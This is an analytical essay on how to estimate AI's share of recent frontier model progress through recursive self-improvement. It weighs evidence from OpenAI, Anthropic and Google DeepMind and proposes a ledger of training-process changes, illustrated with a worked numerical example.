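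The timing makes it unlikely that a loop contributed much to the start of the acceleration. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, and post-training comes after that. Much of the code behind a base model released in February 2026 would therefore have been in place by autumn 2025, and any AI discoveries in it would have had to come from even earlier models. A loop could have contributed more to the models released later in 2026. Pachocki expects the larger effect in future and, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

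It is also unclear whether the lower loss made OpenAI's models better at finding speedups. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. A METR research note suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise while the loss barely changes, or the loss can fall while scores barely change. If the newer base models mainly predict code better, the next search for speedups may benefit less than the loss curve suggests.

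### A doubling at Anthropic

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, summarises METR's assessment of AI's role in progress at Anthropic. Progress there has become about twice as fast, and METR guesses that AI caused most of the speedup. Training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but the published version redacts the details.

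If all of the doubling came from feedback, the loop gain would be 0.5. If independent progress had also become 30% faster, the loop gain would be 0.35. Any estimate of the loop's strength therefore depends heavily on the redacted factors.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) suggests that Anthropic's doubling may reflect a benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's progress on the ECI also became about twice as fast, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why it should have a different cause.

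This is a serious objection, although two breaks of similar size can have different causes. METR also had information from inside Anthropic that nostalgebraist did not. A record of when Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning, and how much its models improved each time, would help settle the question.

### Kavukcuoglu's statements about Gemini

The *Financial Times* published its interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu on 29 November 2026. Secondary accounts differ on how much of the progress he credited to recursive self-improvement. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) calls it a major factor, and Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it a significant one. Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026) presents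 it as the source of the latest leap. A major factor could account for 30% of an improvement, but describing it as the source of a leap suggests that it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu had discussed this on Google DeepMind's podcast a few days before the interview, and reportedly added that full self-improvement was still some way off. Faisal likewise notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own.

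The reported remarks don't include how much of Gemini 4's improvement came from AI, how much compute the agents control or how much training time they saved. The most relevant figures are about code. The News International cites Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which puts AI's share of the laboratory's production code at more than 75%. The share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

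These figures show that AI took on much more of the work shortly before Google released the first Gemini 4 model in October, but they do not measure how much faster the research went. If, hypothetically, researchers spent 30% of their time writing code and AI reduced this to zero, they would work at most 1.43 times as fast. Training efficiency could improve by less than this, because much of the code may be unrelated to training, or by more, if researchers used the time saved to find better methods.

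Kavukcuoglu's judgement still deserves serious weight. The head of Google DeepMind can see experiments that Google never publishes, compare unreleased models, ask teams what they would have done without agents, and see which projects used the extra chips. Someone in that position may well recognise a large change months before anyone can measure it properly. How Google allocates compute also supports the claim, since a company short of chips has little reason to give any to agents that achieve nothing.

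Managers rarely see what would have happened without AI, and their staff may overestimate how much time it saves them. Kavukcuoglu also has an interest in making Google's progress look impressive. But announcing recursive self-improvement is risky for the company while competitors are calling for limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, for example, writes that self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided. Kavukcuoglu's statement is therefore good evidence that AI contributed substantially to Gemini 4, but weak evidence for any particular share of the progress.

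### Telling the loop from its rivals

Some of the progress may come from more and newer chips rather than better methods. The News International reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Plotting each model's loss against its training compute, instead of its release date, can help separate the two effects. A model that only used more compute should lie on the old curve, while one trained with better methods should lie below it. But this test doesn't detect faster kernels. AlphaEvolve's kernel reduces the time chips take to perform the training operations, not the number of operations, so its benefit would look like extra compute. Developers would have to publish chip-hours and chip types as well as the number of operations to show that benefit.

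Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark result by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and a simple additive model explained 88% of the variation in scores. A laboratory could use the same design to measure how much its own data had contributed to its progress.

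Patel and Han warn that data may matter less for large models. Their experiment, like the plot of loss against operations, does not measure gains from faster kernels. Gains from better data may also come from the loop. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements by testing different datasets. If Gemini designed the filter that selected its successor's data, the gain from that filter belongs to the loop, so a developer has to record both the kind of improvement and who found it.

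If human researchers had proposed and tested the main ideas behind Spud before agents could do much research, those ideas count as independent progress, even if AI later wrote the code. Laboratories could check the dates in their experiment logs. This check will become harder as researchers and agents develop ideas together.

Outsiders can't work out AI's share of progress by estimating normal human progress and subtracting it from the total, because the estimates are too uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, and that different assumptions can change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The difference between threefold and tenfold progress is 1.20 in natural log units, which is more than three times a 30% saving and about 120 times the saving from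 AlphaEvolve's kernel.

**Reinforcement learning.** Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If capability rises while the loss stays the same, the cause probably lies outside pretraining. So reinforcement learning could explain Anthropic's faster progress on the ECI, but not OpenAI's faster fall in loss, unless the models it improved also supplied or selected better pretraining data.

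Gains at fixed perplexity can be large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared openly available reasoning models with equal perplexity and found that their ECI scores rose at 52% of the rate of the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). The causes of these gains are also hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, but developers had introduced more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute for running models at about the same time. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration.

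A company's models can also improve through ideas from outside the company. The Muon optimiser, for example, came from a public contest to train a small model quickly, and other developers later used it for GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. An idea that spreads like this should improve several companies' models soon after it is published, while a gain from one company's loop should appear in that company's models first. But if the companies all have similarly capable agents, their loops could speed up at the same time, so timing alone is not always enough to identify the cause.

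### What developers should record

A developer can answer many of these questions by keeping a ledger of changes to its training process. For each change, the ledger should include:

- **The change and what it replaced.** Without the previous version, nobody can tell whether two entries describe the same improvement.
- **The saving at deployment.** This should be the reduction in chip-hours needed to reach the same loss, measured in the full training process.
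- **The model and harness that found it.** A product name such as "Codex" is not enough, because the model behind the name changes.
- **The training run that first used it.** This shows which later model could have benefited and whether that model then powered another search.
- **The human work.** The entry should state who had the idea, who wrote the evaluator, and how long people spent on setting up the search, reviewing the result and deploying it.
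- **All the searches, including failures.** Their number and cost show how much the company had to spend for each success.

The scale at which a gain is measured matters particularly for new architectures. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that recorded only the small test would greatly underestimate the gain in the larger run. For other methods, the benefit could shrink with scale.

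Publishing every entry would reveal valuable methods to competitors. But OpenAI also gave competitors useful information when it published its loss figures, and Pachocki argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that drawback. Companies could publish totals and let an outside evaluator inspect the individual entries. The published summary must still include details of the non-AI factors, because outsiders need them to judge AI's share, as the METR assessment of Anthropic shows.

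### A worked example

Suppose Model B would take 100 days to train with the old methods, and one kernel accounts for 10 of those days. Model A powers the first searches, and Model B powers the next one. Every saving is for the same chips and the same final loss. All entries are invented, and the third is a human discovery for comparison:

| Change | Found by | First used to train | Saving at deployment | Human work | Searches |
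|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kernel made twice as fast | Model A | Model B | 5% | 3 weeks | 10 |
| 2. Better data filter | Model A, from a researcher's idea | Model B | 20% | 8 weeks | 4 |
| 3. Better learning-rate schedule | Researchers | Model B | 10% | 25 weeks | None |
| 4. Same kernel made twice as fast again | Model B | Model C | 2.6% | 1 week | 15 |

The first three savings add up to 35%, but each applies only to the training time that the previous ones left. The training time for Model B is therefore

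100 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68.4 days

which is a reduction of 31.6%. The fourth change reduces the time to 66.6 days for a model trained to the same loss. In log units, the four savings are 0.051, 0.223, 0.105 and 0.027, for a total of 0.406.

The choice of baseline can cause double counting. After the fourth change, the kernel is four times as fast as the original, which cuts its time in the original 100-day run from 10 days to 2.5. This saves 7.5% of the run compared with using the original kernel. If the company adds this to the 5% from the first change, the total is 12.5%, more than the 10% of the run that the kernel originally took. The 2.6% in the table avoids this because it measures only the additional saving.

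Two teams can also claim the same discovery. AI's share of the total saving is 74% if the AI team gets full credit for the data filter, but only 19% if the researcher who had the idea does. If both claim full credit, the shares add up to 155%. Recording the human work lets readers see how strongly the result depends on how credit is split, although it does not determine the right split.

Failed searches also reduce the net savings. Model A found one kernel improvement in 10 searches, and Model B found one in 15. If each search used as much compute as 0.1 days of training, Model A's searches would have used the equivalent of 1 day and saved 5 days in the original run. Model B's would have used 1.5 days and saved only 1.8, though later runs could also benefit. Counting only the successful search would make Model B's discovery look much more worthwhile than it was.

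Even if AI found 74% of the total saving, most of that did not come from the loop. Model B was the first model trained with any of Model A's discoveries, so the loop could have contributed only to Model B's own discovery, the fourth change, which accounts for about 7% of the total. Model B also benefited from independent progress, so some or all of that 7% might have happened without the loop. The company could start to test this by giving Model A the kernel from the first change and another 15 searches. If Model A also made the kernel twice as fast, there would be little reason to credit the loop.
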